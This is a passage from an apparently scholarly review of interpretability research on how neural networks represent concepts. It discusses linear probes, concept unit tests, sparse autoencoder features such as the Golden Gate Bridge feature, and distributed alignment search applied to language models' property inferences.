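Their argument starts from how a language model chooses the next word. The model turns the text so far into a list of activations, λ, and has a list of numbers γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). If the next word must be either "king" or "queen", the log odds of "queen" are therefore

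λ · γ(queen) − λ · γ(king) = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the difference within every such pair points in the same direction, g, then the log odds for each pair are a positive multiple of λ · g. So the subspace version implies the measurement version, with g as the probe.

Changing a concept without affecting others requires adding a vector a that satisfies a · g > 0 and a · g′ = 0, where g is the direction that measures the concept and g′ is the direction for any other concept that can vary independently. In a two-dimensional example, suppose g is (1, 1) for female against male and g′ is (0, 1) for French against English. Adding g would raise the score for French by 1, so the model might switch language as well as gender. Adding (1, 0) raises the score for female by 1 and leaves the score for French unchanged. The vector that measures gender therefore differs from the one that changes it.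 Park and colleagues redefined angles in the space, using what they call a causal inner product, so that the two vectors coincide. They used this inner product to construct both vectors in experiments on LLaMA-2.

This matters for TCAV because a step along a probe's direction may change more than the intended property. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were more often about men, a probe for French could pick up gender too. Similarly, if many of the striped pictures showed animals outdoors, some of a zebra classifier's sensitivity to "stripes" could be sensitivity to grassland.

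Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the theory's proofs cover only a model's last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. The theory also depends on pairs of single words with opposite values, such as "king" and "queen", and "dog" has no such counterpart. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to categories that lack such pairs and estimated vectors for over 900 concepts, including "animal". However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the geometric patterns in both papers appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't.

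As one qualification of the hypothesis, Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Joshua Engels and others that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Saturday and Sunday are neighbours on the circle, so a straight boundary can separate them from the other five days, and a linear probe for "weekend" should work. But no single vector moves every day on to the next, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points a different way from the step from Thursday to Friday. A linear probe can therefore succeed even when the representation is not a direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same point about vision models, in which a linear classifier can separate classes even if they don't differ by a consistent direction.

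### Unit tests for concepts

None of these methods tests whether a network uses the same representation of a property in different settings. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) made this one of four tests based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts. They created pictures of simple figures that varied in layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (oval, rectangle or polygon) and outline (clean or fuzzy), and the 18 combinations had invented names such as "dax" and "blick". They tested five image models, three of them already trained on other pictures, and used linear classifiers to read both the names and the separate properties from the models' activations.

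The test of grounding was whether the name changed when the relevant property of the picture changed. Accuracy was about 98%. In another test, each name had its own colour in 99% of the training pictures, which made colour a misleading clue. The three pretrained models still got about 75% right on pictures where colour no longer helped, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

To test reuse, they trained a classifier to detect a concept, such as a vertical layout, using only ovals with clean outlines, then tested it on figures with other shapes and outlines. It was right about 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing the layout. Training on more combinations of shape and outline improved its accuracy. So the models represent "vertical" similarly enough across figures for one classifier to detect it, but a classifier trained on only one kind of figure is far from perfect on the others.

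Lovering and Pavlick also tested whether the representations are modular by deleting the most prominent direction for layout. The classifiers could still mostly read shape and outline, while accuracy on layout fell to around chance.

Every model failed the remaining test, which was causal. Deleting the layout detector's direction should have stopped the naming classifier from distinguishing figures that differed only in layout, but it still distinguished them far more often than chance. Deleting more directions damaged everything, including shape and outline. The classifier must have been getting the layout from something that the detector did not use. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the models may also represent whole combinations, such as "horizontal oval", as units. They add that their deletion method may be at fault.

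In these experiments, the naming of figures still worked after the deletion of a direction that a detector relied on. Deleting a model's "dog" direction might likewise leave it able to categorise dogs. If the model could still make inferences about dogs' hormones after the deletion, a researcher would therefore have to show that it could no longer categorise dogs before treating the result as evidence that categorisation and induction use separate representations.

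The reuse test is also narrow, because it changes the setting but keeps the same task. Whether the figure is a vertical oval or a vertical rectangle, the task is to say what it looks like. To test induction, one would teach a model that vertical ovals have some hidden property and see whether it extends the property to vertical rectangles. Later experiments on language models test some directions on two different judgments.

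### Whether examples can settle what a direction represents

The philosopher Tim Räz argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023) that methods like TCAV are unreliable because they rely on examples. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning. In his view, a network has some of the meaning of "cat" if it represents what can be inferred from something being a cat, such as that it is an animal and probably has four legs. A set of cat photographs is only part of the extension, and many meanings fit the same photographs. For example, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane. Räz compares this with W. V. O. Quine's argument that what people point at never fully determines what they are referring to.

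He has a further objection to network dissection, a method that matches the image regions that most activate a neuron with a fixed list of labels. The best match may still be wrong, because the right concept may not be on the list. The same problem can arise with probes, as it did for a network trained on the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes on its activations distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but probes that distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's were 99% accurate. Researchers who had tried only black and white could have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

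Defenders of TCAV can answer that the analyst is free to keep adding examples that distinguish between the remaining meanings. To find out whether a direction represents stripes or just strong contrast, she could include chessboards among the counterexamples. Räz grants that the number and variety of examples are unlimited in principle, but says they are limited in practice.

He also suggests two remedies of his own. Researchers could check whether methods with different weaknesses find the same concept. Agreement should raise confidence in the result but would not prove it. They could also use artificial data in which they know every property of every picture, much as Lovering and Pavlick did.

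A different reply is that Quine's argument applies to people too. Nobody concludes that a child lacks the concept of a dog because the dogs she has pointed at would also fit some other concept. This is a fair reply to the claim that examples can never settle meaning, but adults can also judge what a child means by what she expects. If she expects a real dog to have bones and a toy dog to need no food, she evidently means more by "dog" than a shape. For a network, the equivalent evidence would be its inferences about properties that its input doesn't show.

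Räz believes there is already some evidence that networks may learn inferential relations between concepts as well as their extensions. A network trained only to label scenes, such as airfields and hangars, developed neurons that seem to detect aeroplanes, so it had apparently learned that aeroplanes go with hangars. This evidence is modest, though, because the network used the aeroplane to recognise the hangar, which is still categorisation. To test induction, one could show the network a hangar with its doors shut and check its activations for any sign of an aeroplane inside.

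## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and other sparse autoencoder features

Methods that start from labelled examples can find only the concepts a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features without using labels. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic found in its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When Anthropic announced the work in May 2024, it claimed to have identified how the model represents millions of concepts.

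Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) were more cautious in the paper behind the announcement, *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They showed that many features respond to recognisable things and that some affect what the model writes, but said they had no rigorous way to tell whether the features capture the model's computations faithfully.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders assume the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents many more things than a layer has dimensions. This is possible if each thing has its own direction, the directions are nearly at right angles, and only a few are in use at once. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions by rewriting each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

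The autoencoder has two layers. The encoder calculates how active each feature is:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the model's activations, and wᵢ and bᵢ are weights that the autoencoder learns. The decoder then tries to reproduce x by adding up the features' directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by its feature's activity:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average, over a large amount of text, of

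loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)|dᵢ|

The squared term is the error in reproducing the activations. The other term penalises activity, so a feature should stay off unless it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. Each activity is multiplied by the length of its direction, |dᵢ|, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making activities tiny and directions very long.

Suppose a part of x of size r lies along one feature's direction, which has length one, and no other feature covers it. The feature's best activity f is the value that minimises (r − f)² + λf, which is r − λ/2, or zero if r is less than λ/2. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, so the best activity would be 7.5 for a part of size 10 and zero for a part of size 2. A sparse autoencoder can therefore leave out faint information even if the model uses it.

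"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, trained on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so roughly 12 million were active. The "millions" in Anthropic's claim must be a count of these active features, because nobody could check each one. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 random neurons. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, write an explanation of each and use it to predict activity on new text. The predictions were significantly better on average for the features. This is good evidence that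 features are easier to interpret than neurons, but it doesn't show that each of the 12 million is a concept.

### What activates the bridge feature

Researchers label a feature according to the texts that activate it most. For the bridge feature, nearly all of these referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. To check the label, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active, on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it fits cleanly). The label fitted the texts with strong activations well, while some weaker activations came from texts about similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

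The feature was also the most active one on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It even responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text, so the feature can't just be detecting the English words.

This evidence is close to evidence of categorisation, since the feature separates inputs about the bridge from other inputs. But a text can be about the bridge without containing anything to categorise as the bridge. For example, the feature is active when a tourist writes about hoping to see the bridge before sunset, so it may represent the bridge as a topic rather than the judgement that something is the bridge. Räz's worry about examples also applies, since several meanings could fit the same texts and pictures.

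The ratings show that the bridge is usually the subject when the feature is active. They don't measure how often the feature is active when the bridge is the subject. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure, partly because it is difficult to produce an unbiased set of texts about a concept. A feature that missed a tenth of all references to the bridge could still have the same label and ratings.

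### What steering changed

Templeton and colleagues also fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal activity while the model answered questions, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed a feature for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. They had labelled both features from the texts that activate them and then steered the model in contexts where the features were inactive. The labels could easily have failed to predict the effects, so their success is good evidence that the features influence what the model writes.

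Steering is weaker evidence about what the features do in ordinary use. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod points out in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) that steering usually requires a level of activity that a feature would not normally reach, and that it often breaks the model. For example, a steered model that claims to be a bridge is evidently not using its information about bridges in the usual way.

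The activation and steering results do not show whether a model uses the bridge feature to apply a newly learned fact about the bridge. To test this, a researcher could tell the model that engineers have found an unusual alloy in the bridge's cables, then show it a photograph of the bridge and ask what the cables contain. If the model needs the feature to apply the new fact, suppressing the feature should stop it from mentioning the alloy but leave its answers about the Eiffel Tower intact. This would still not test induction about a category, because the Golden Gate Bridge is a single thing with no members. The transport feature would be more suitable for that. The researcher could teach the model something new about ferries and tunnels, then see whether changing the feature affects how readily the model extends this to trains.

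One feature in the same study comes closer to linking the two uses. It is active on the names of functions that add numbers in computer code, including functions that only call another function that adds, but not on those that call one that multiplies. Templeton and colleagues fixed this feature at five times its maximum activation while the model read a function that multiplies two numbers, and asked for the output given 1 and 2. The model answered 3 instead of 2, and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

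A single intervention changed both how the model classified the function and what it inferred about the output, as one would expect if classification and inference shared a representation. But this is only one example, and the model may have described the function to fit the 3 it had already written. The inference also differs from the hormone example, because anything that adds 1 and 2 must return 3, while a corgi can be a dog without having a particular hormone.

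### Whether a feature is a concept

Researchers often treat calling a feature a concept as a matter of wording. Templeton and colleagues introduce features as the meaningful concepts that networks represent as directions. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) states that it uses "directions", "features" and "concepts" interchangeably. This does no harm in a paper that measures how much features overlap and how often they are active together. But if every feature is a concept by definition, a dictionary with 12 million working features contains 12 million concepts, and no experiment could show otherwise.

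Whether the bridge feature counts as a concept depends on the definition. It probably does in Barez and colleagues' sense, because it responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. Machery requires a concept to be a body of knowledge, which rules the feature out, because it is a direction and contains no facts about the bridge by itself. At most, it gives the rest of the network access to those facts. In Shea's terms, it is more plausibly a concept of the bridge than a conception of it.

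The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that finding a system's concepts is not enough to understand it. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing either an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even when the proposition is clear, we may not know whether the system believes it, has it as a goal or merely supposes it.

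This matters for induction because a person who infers that a corgi has the hormone is inferring a proposition. A "corgi" feature and a "hormone" feature could both be active whether the model takes corgis to have the hormone or to lack it. Chalmers also distinguishes beliefs that are active at a given moment, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from inactive but available beliefs, which it would encode in its weights. At any moment, most of what a model has learned about dogs would be in its weights. A sparse autoencoder decomposes only the activations, so it can show that dogs are the subject without showing what the model would infer about them.

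### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often has several specific features where a smaller one had a single general feature, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a feature for dogs might be replaced by separate features for corgis, terriers and so on. In a related problem called absorption, a general feature remains but doesn't activate in some cases it should cover, because a more specific feature has taken over its role.

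The autoencoder's loss function can encourage both. Suppose terriers produce the activations (1, 0) and corgis produce (1, 1), where the first number measures what all dogs share. Each of the following dictionaries can reproduce both pairs of activations exactly.

| Features and their directions | Activities for terriers | Activities for corgis | Penalty for corgis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" (1, 0) and "corgi traits" (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
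| "Dog" (1, 0) and "corgi" (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The penalty for terriers is λ in both cases, so training favours the second dictionary, in which the "dog" feature is inactive for corgis. Its label would still be "dogs", because every text that activates it is about dogs. Ratings of those texts would not reveal that it misses corgis.

Absorption could also mislead a researcher testing property inheritance. If she suppressed the "dog" feature and the model still inferred that corgis have the hormone, she might conclude that the inference doesn't depend on corgis being dogs. But the feature was already off for corgis, and what they share with other dogs was still in the activations as the first number. The model might treat corgis as dogs for every purpose, even though the dictionary's "dog" feature doesn't cover them.

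In June 2026, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues measured how well features form hierarchies in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They trained six kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of networks that process images. For the most part, they linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was usually active when the specific one was. Ideally, whenever a tennis racket feature is active, a tennis feature should be active too, and at least as strongly on average.

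In a standard autoencoder trained on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, about 2,120 features, roughly a third of the total, formed a hierarchy. It was mostly two levels deep, with only about 80 features at the third level or below. One of the designs meant to encourage hierarchies produced a much deeper one, with 1,147 of its 3,341 linked features that far down. Another design had a hierarchy built in. Its upper and lower features were active together as intended, but the lower ones, which were supposed to be more specific, generally were not.

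Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form of absorption, in which a general feature stayed active alongside a specific one but tended to be weaker when the specific one was stronger. They suggest that the pressure for sparsity may be partly responsible, and that a less sparse dictionary with consistent hierarchies could be more useful.

Some of the hierarchies make sense, but others would be a poor basis for induction. One hierarchy put different kinds of bird under a "birds" feature but also included angels, presumably because they have wings. Another put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under a shared "pool" feature. People who learn that swimming pools contain a certain chemical would not expect to find it in billiard tables. If a model's inferences followed such features, it would make distinctive errors that researchers could look for.

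### Features that come and go

Adding a word to a phrase can also switch features off. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the features active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, between 20% and 60% of the plain noun's features typically switched off, and more adjectives led to greater losses. One would instead expect the features for "shovel" to remain and some for "yellow" to be added, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

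Absorption may contribute, since a "yellow shovel" feature could replace a "shovel" feature, but it is probably not the main cause, because autoencoders designed to reduce it showed much the same pattern. Counting features as on or off makes the change look more drastic than it is. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier in the network, and on the noun itself most of these had fallen to around zero without being strongly suppressed. The model may already have used the information before the autoencoder stopped detecting it.

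Bolik and colleagues also tested whether features reflect how typical a member is of its category. They measured the similarity between a category and a member as the number of features the two words shared, divided by the number active for either. If "bird" and "robin" each activated 40 features and shared 20, their similarity would be 20/60, or about 0.33. Groupings based on these similarities partly matched human categories, though somewhat less well than groupings based on the original activations. Within most categories, the similarities barely correlated with people's typicality ratings.

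A model could therefore group robins and penguins as birds without representing robins as the better examples. The features lack human-like typicality, but the model may still have its own version. Bolik and colleagues did not test the model's inferences. Their main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, although they report broadly similar trends in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

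The features a sparse autoencoder finds can also depend on the training run. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found that separately trained autoencoders learn mostly different features, even when the runs differ only in their random seed. If one run finds a feature for corgis and another doesn't, the difference can't come from the model, which is the same in both cases. Before claiming that a model has a particular feature, a researcher should at least check that it reappears when she trains the autoencoder again.

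Ognev and colleagues' own result, from September 2026, is more encouraging. They trained a single dictionary to serve four language models, each with about 1 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but a feature was supposed to mean the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. The correlation between models in a feature's activity was also 1.8 times as high as with separate dictionaries whose features were matched after training. Ognev and colleagues could also add a new model by training only an encoder and decoder for it, leaving the dictionary unchanged.

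Part of this agreement is due to the method. During training, the models had to use the same features for each piece of text, and the autoencoder's loss was lower if one model's features could reproduce another's activations. Ognev and colleagues accept that some of their measures may partly reflect this training setup. But they did not train the features to have matching descriptions, and the descriptions still transferred from one model to another.

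The result makes it less likely that features are accidents of training, since accidental features would probably not work so well across four models. But another shared dictionary might fit the same four models equally well while dividing dogs into breeds differently, so the result doesn't show that there is only one correct dictionary.

### The strong feature hypothesis and holism

The strong feature hypothesis is that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions, each with a single meaning that people can understand. If it were true, a large enough dictionary would describe everything a model has learned. The weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions is much better supported, and the bridge feature is one such direction.

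One difficulty for the strong hypothesis is that there is no obvious list of simple concepts for the directions to match. "Dog" might be one concept or a combination of breeds. A network could represent three colours and three shapes with six directions, but a large dictionary could still have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape. At the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every piece of text in its training data. It would reproduce the activations perfectly, but it would not show what the texts have in common.

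Some directions might have a clear role in a computation but no meaning that a reader could find in the text. For example, a network might count how many times it has applied some operation. Looking at the texts that activate such a feature would be a poor way to discover what it does.

Another objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without having an internal state that represents it. A chess player may move knights correctly without looking up a stored rule. If all knowledge had to be represented, the player would also need to know how to use those representations, which would take further representations, and so on without end. To avoid this regress, the system must at some point be built to behave correctly without consulting a representation.

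The linear network that Saxe and colleagues analysed extends a new property from the canary to the salmon because their activations are similar, and no unit represents the belief that animals tend to share such properties. If language models work like this, researchers could search a dictionary for a feature meaning "dogs share their hormones" and find nothing, even though the model reliably makes the inductive inference. They would have to study how the network uses its features for dogs and hormones.

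Grindrod considers whether features challenge holism about meaning, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. Features suggest an alternative, in which the meaning of "king" is a combination of features such as "masculine" and "royal".

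Grindrod argues that holism survives this challenge, provided that the features are countable. On his view, a word's meaning consists in its relations to its neighbours rather than its position along particular dimensions. Two models therefore represent "dog" alike to the extent that its nearest neighbours, perhaps "puppy" and "wolf", are the same in both. If he is right, disagreement between dictionaries matters less than it seems to, because different sets of features could describe the same relations between words.

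Both views suggest that researchers should be careful about testing one feature at a time. If the meaning of "dog" is a combination of features, suppressing one of them removes only part of the meaning. If the meaning depends on relations, the same change might leave most of the word's neighbours in place. On either view, it would be unsurprising if a model still made sensible inferences about dogs after losing its "dog" feature, and that result would be little evidence about whether categorisation and induction share a representation.

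### The case for features as useful units

A feature can help researchers predict a model's behaviour even if it is not one of the network's true components or the only correct way to describe its activations. Similarly, a software tester may divide a program's possible inputs into groups and try a few from each, assuming that the program treats members of a group alike. This grouping helps the tester find faults whether or not it corresponds to anything in the program.

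The best example in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is a feature for errors in code. It was active on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and on other errors, such as division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. Someone who had trained a probe on spelling mistakes might never have discovered this. When Templeton and colleagues increased the feature's activity, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they made it strongly negative, the model responded to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the fault. Describing the feature as one for code errors is useful because it correctly predicts these different effects, although they suspect that other features represent other kinds of error.

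Features can also reveal steps in a model's reasoning. Grindrod describes later work by Anthropic on how a model completes "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". The researchers found that features for Texas became active and increased the probability of "Austin", although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. This is closer to induction than anything the bridge feature did, because the model used Dallas's location to reach a conclusion that was not in the text.

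However, the model could have learned both facts during training, so it didn't need to extend a new fact to another case. A stronger test would teach a model one invented fact about cities in Texas and another about cities in California, then ask about Dallas while replacing the Texas features with California ones. If the model placed Dallas in California and also gave it the Californian property, the same features would support both judgements. If only one answer changed, the other would have to depend on something else.

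## How language models pass properties from a category to its members

Language models can apply something they have just read about dogs to corgis. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested four models on inferences of this kind, then swapped parts of the models' activations between prompts to find out what the answers depend on. They combined a new fact about a category with an intervention, which nobody did with the bridge feature. But they never asked the models whether corgis are dogs, so their results are limited evidence about categorisation.

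### An invented property

A typical prompt was "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?", with an instruction to answer yes or no. "Daxable" is an invented word, so being daxable is a blank property. The categories were ordinary, unlike those in the invented taxonomy that Sobotka and colleagues taught their models.

Rodriguez and colleagues took 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, such as toys and dolls, from a collection of everyday objects. They then paired each category with an equal number of non-members, half of them the most similar to the category and half the least similar, for a total of 4,032 pairs. They built the set twice, using a different measure of similarity each time. One measure, SPoSE, is based on experiments in which people chose the odd one out of three objects. The other, word-sense similarity, is based on how words occur in text and has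 a separate entry for each sense of a word, such as the bat that flies and the bat that hits a ball.

The models were Mistral 7B Instruct, Llama 3 8B Instruct and two sizes of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each gives a probability to every possible next token, and Rodriguez and colleagues compared only the two that mattered:

P_rel(Yes) = p(Yes) / [p(Yes) + p(No)]

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, its relative probability of "Yes" is 0.75. An answer counts as correct if this figure is above 0.5 for a member of the category and below 0.5 for anything else. The models were correct on 79% to 85% of the SPoSE pairs and 84% to 90% of the word-sense pairs, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are slightly inflated, because Rodriguez and colleagues used the wording that gave the best results for each model.

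They also found an effect of similarity. These are the answers of the larger Gemma model when the prompt stated that garden tools are daxable:

| Are these daxable? | Garden tool? | SPoSE similarity to garden tools | P_rel(Yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovels | Yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hoses | Yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Spears | No | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Ham | No | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Shovels and hoses are both garden tools, but the model was more confident about shovels, much as Sloman's participants were more confident about robins than penguins. The averages show the same pattern. The models usually extended the property to members, even those dissimilar to the category, and seldom to non-members, but within each group they were more likely to answer yes when the similarity was high. The main exception was Llama 3, which tended to answer yes even for non-members if their SPoSE similarity was high.

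Across all pairs, the correlation between similarity and P_rel(Yes) was 0.59 to 0.68 for SPoSE and 0.26 to 0.42 for word-sense similarity. A model that used only membership would also correlate better with SPoSE, so this difference doesn't show that the models rely on the kind of similarity that people perceive. Rodriguez and colleagues represented each category in SPoSE by a prototype, the average of its members' positions, and members tend to be close to their own average. Similarity and membership predicted the same answer for 671 of the 1,018 SPoSE pairs they set aside for testing, but for only 536 of the word-sense pairs. The comparison of shovels with hoses is better evidence of an effect of similarity because membership is the same for both.

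Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether the models were ignoring the property and just answering whether hoses are garden tools. They used prompts in which the properties didn't match, for example stating that birds are daxable and asking whether robins "have feps". The right answer to these prompts is always no. A model that only checked membership would get about half of them right, but the four models got 83% to 98% right.

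Sloman never tested people on pairs such as birds and bats, where neither is a kind of the other. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that people may use category membership to decide whether to extend a property and similarity to decide how confidently to extend it, which would be easy to test.

### Distributed alignment search

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the internal states behind these answers using distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS starts with a hypothesis about the steps of a computation, which here was that the model works out whether the second thing is a kind of the first, then uses the result to decide whether the property carries over.

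If some part of the activations holds the result of the first step, copying that part from one prompt to another should transfer the result too. Suppose the model outputs "no" when asked whether orchids are daxable given that birds are, and "yes" when asked the same about robins. The researcher runs both prompts, replaces the relevant part of the activations in the orchid prompt with the same part from the robin prompt, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. If the hypothesis is right and she has found the right part, the model should now output "yes" for orchids.

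The difficulty is to find the right part, because it may not correspond to particular entries in the list of activations. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that should say yes only if two statements are both true. Its two activations are a rotated version of its two inputs, and it says yes if they add up to more than 1.8:

| Input (1 = true, 0 = false) | Activations | Sum | Answer |
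|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | No |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | Yes |

Suppose we want to change the first statement from false to true in the first row. Copying the first activation from the second row gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still outputs no. This fails because each activation mixes information about both statements. If we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1), with one entry for each statement. Copying the first entry now gives (1, 1), and rotating this forward gives (0.60, 1.28), so the network outputs yes.

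In a large model nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. If h(base) and h(source) are the activations from the two prompts and R is the rotation, the new activations are

h(new) = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R h(base) + m ∘ R h(source)]

where ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and m is a list with 1 for each rotated entry to copy and 0 for each one to keep. The copied entries together make up a subspace. Training adjusts R, but not the model, until the model's answers after a swap match the hypothesis as often as possible. Rodriguez and colleagues used a version called Boundless DAS, from Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, which also learns how many entries to copy. The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of new swaps after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts.

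A search this flexible could find a way of controlling a model that is unrelated to how the model normally works. For a layer with 4,096 activations, the rotation contains 16.8 million numbers, and Rodriguez and colleagues trained it on 3,000 prompts. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could partly control even an untrained network if its hidden layer was much larger than its input. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore added a control task similar to Hewitt and Liang's, in which swaps had to make the model favour the unrelated words "chart" and "view" instead of "Yes" and "No". Success was always lower than in the real task, so the method found something about the models rather than merely fitting its training prompts.

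Swaps worked well at the end of the words for the second category, around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the larger Gemma, but poorly at the words for the first. This is expected because these models process text from left to right and can't relate corgis to dogs until they reach "corgis".

### Membership and similarity in one subspace

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested whether the subspace carries membership or similarity. They separated pairs on which the two agree (similar members and dissimilar non-members) from pairs on which they conflict (dissimilar members and similar non-members). In one experiment, they trained the rotation only on pairs that agree, so it could succeed by finding either kind of information. In every model, it worked well on new pairs that agree but much less well on pairs that conflict, so training tended to find similarity when either kind of information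 was sufficient.

That result may say more about the search than about the models. In a second experiment they trained the rotation on all kinds of pairs, where only membership reliably gives the right answer. These are the best results for each model with the SPoSE pairs:

| Model | Correct answers without a swap | Successful swaps, all pairs | Successful swaps, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
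| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 85% | 67% |

Success fell by 17 or 18 percentage points on conflicting pairs, but by only 3 to 5 points with word-sense similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models' representations, meaning that even a subspace chosen for membership encodes similarity.

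A simpler explanation for the drop is that the models were probably worse on conflicting pairs to begin with. Wu and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy on the task mostly limits how well swaps can do. If the larger Gemma wrongly treats spears as daxable, a perfect swap from the spear prompt will transfer the mistake and count as a failure under the hypothesis. Mistral got 80% of the SPoSE pairs right, and conflicting pairs made up about a third of the test set. If it got 90% of the other pairs right, which is only an assumption, it must have got about 61% of the conflicting ones right, close to the 65% success rate of swaps on those pairs.

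So the subspace may just represent the model's answer, including its errors. Similarity would still affect that answer, but earlier layers could represent membership and similarity separately. Repeating the test with only the pairs that the model answers correctly would help test this.

Rodriguez and colleagues did restrict the pairs in this way when they tested whether direction matters. They reversed the prompts and asked whether birds are daxable given that robins are. The models switched from yes to no in 24% to 49% of cases. A model that keeps saying yes isn't necessarily wrong, since people also treat facts about robins as evidence about birds. But membership holds in only one direction, while both measures of similarity are the same in either direction, so a subspace that carried only similarity should work equally well on the reversed prompts.

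In the larger Gemma, swaps at the end of the second noun that had changed "no" to "yes" in the original direction did so in only 7% or 8% of the reversed cases. This is fairly good evidence that the subspace carries some information about which noun is the broader category. In the smaller Gemma, swaps succeeded in 71% to 77% of reversed cases, but only 22% to 27% with a different prompt. Because wording can change the result this much, it is worth testing several prompts before generalising from these subspaces.

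### Whether the subspace represents membership

Rodriguez and colleagues asked the models only about properties. They called the variable they were looking for "B is a kind of A", but took its correct values from the dataset's categories, not from the models' own judgements of membership. They also didn't look separately for a subspace that controls such judgements. The study therefore doesn't compare categorisation with induction, though it is easy to read it that way.

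The larger Gemma's relative probability of "Yes" was 0.99 when extending a property from sea animals to whales, but 0.74 for coral. Sloman's participants agreed that penguins are birds, but the model may also assign a lower probability to coral being a sea animal. Its inference might then follow its categorisation exactly, and similarity would affect both. If it assigns the same probability to coral and whales being sea animals, similarity must affect the inference in some other way.

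A researcher could test this by asking the same models whether corgis are dogs, then applying the rotation that worked for "daxable" to the new question. If copying the values in the subspace from a robin prompt to an orchid prompt also made the model say that orchids are birds, categorisation and property inheritance would share at least that subspace. If it changed only the answer about being daxable, the subspace would be specific to property inheritance, or to questions that mention a property.

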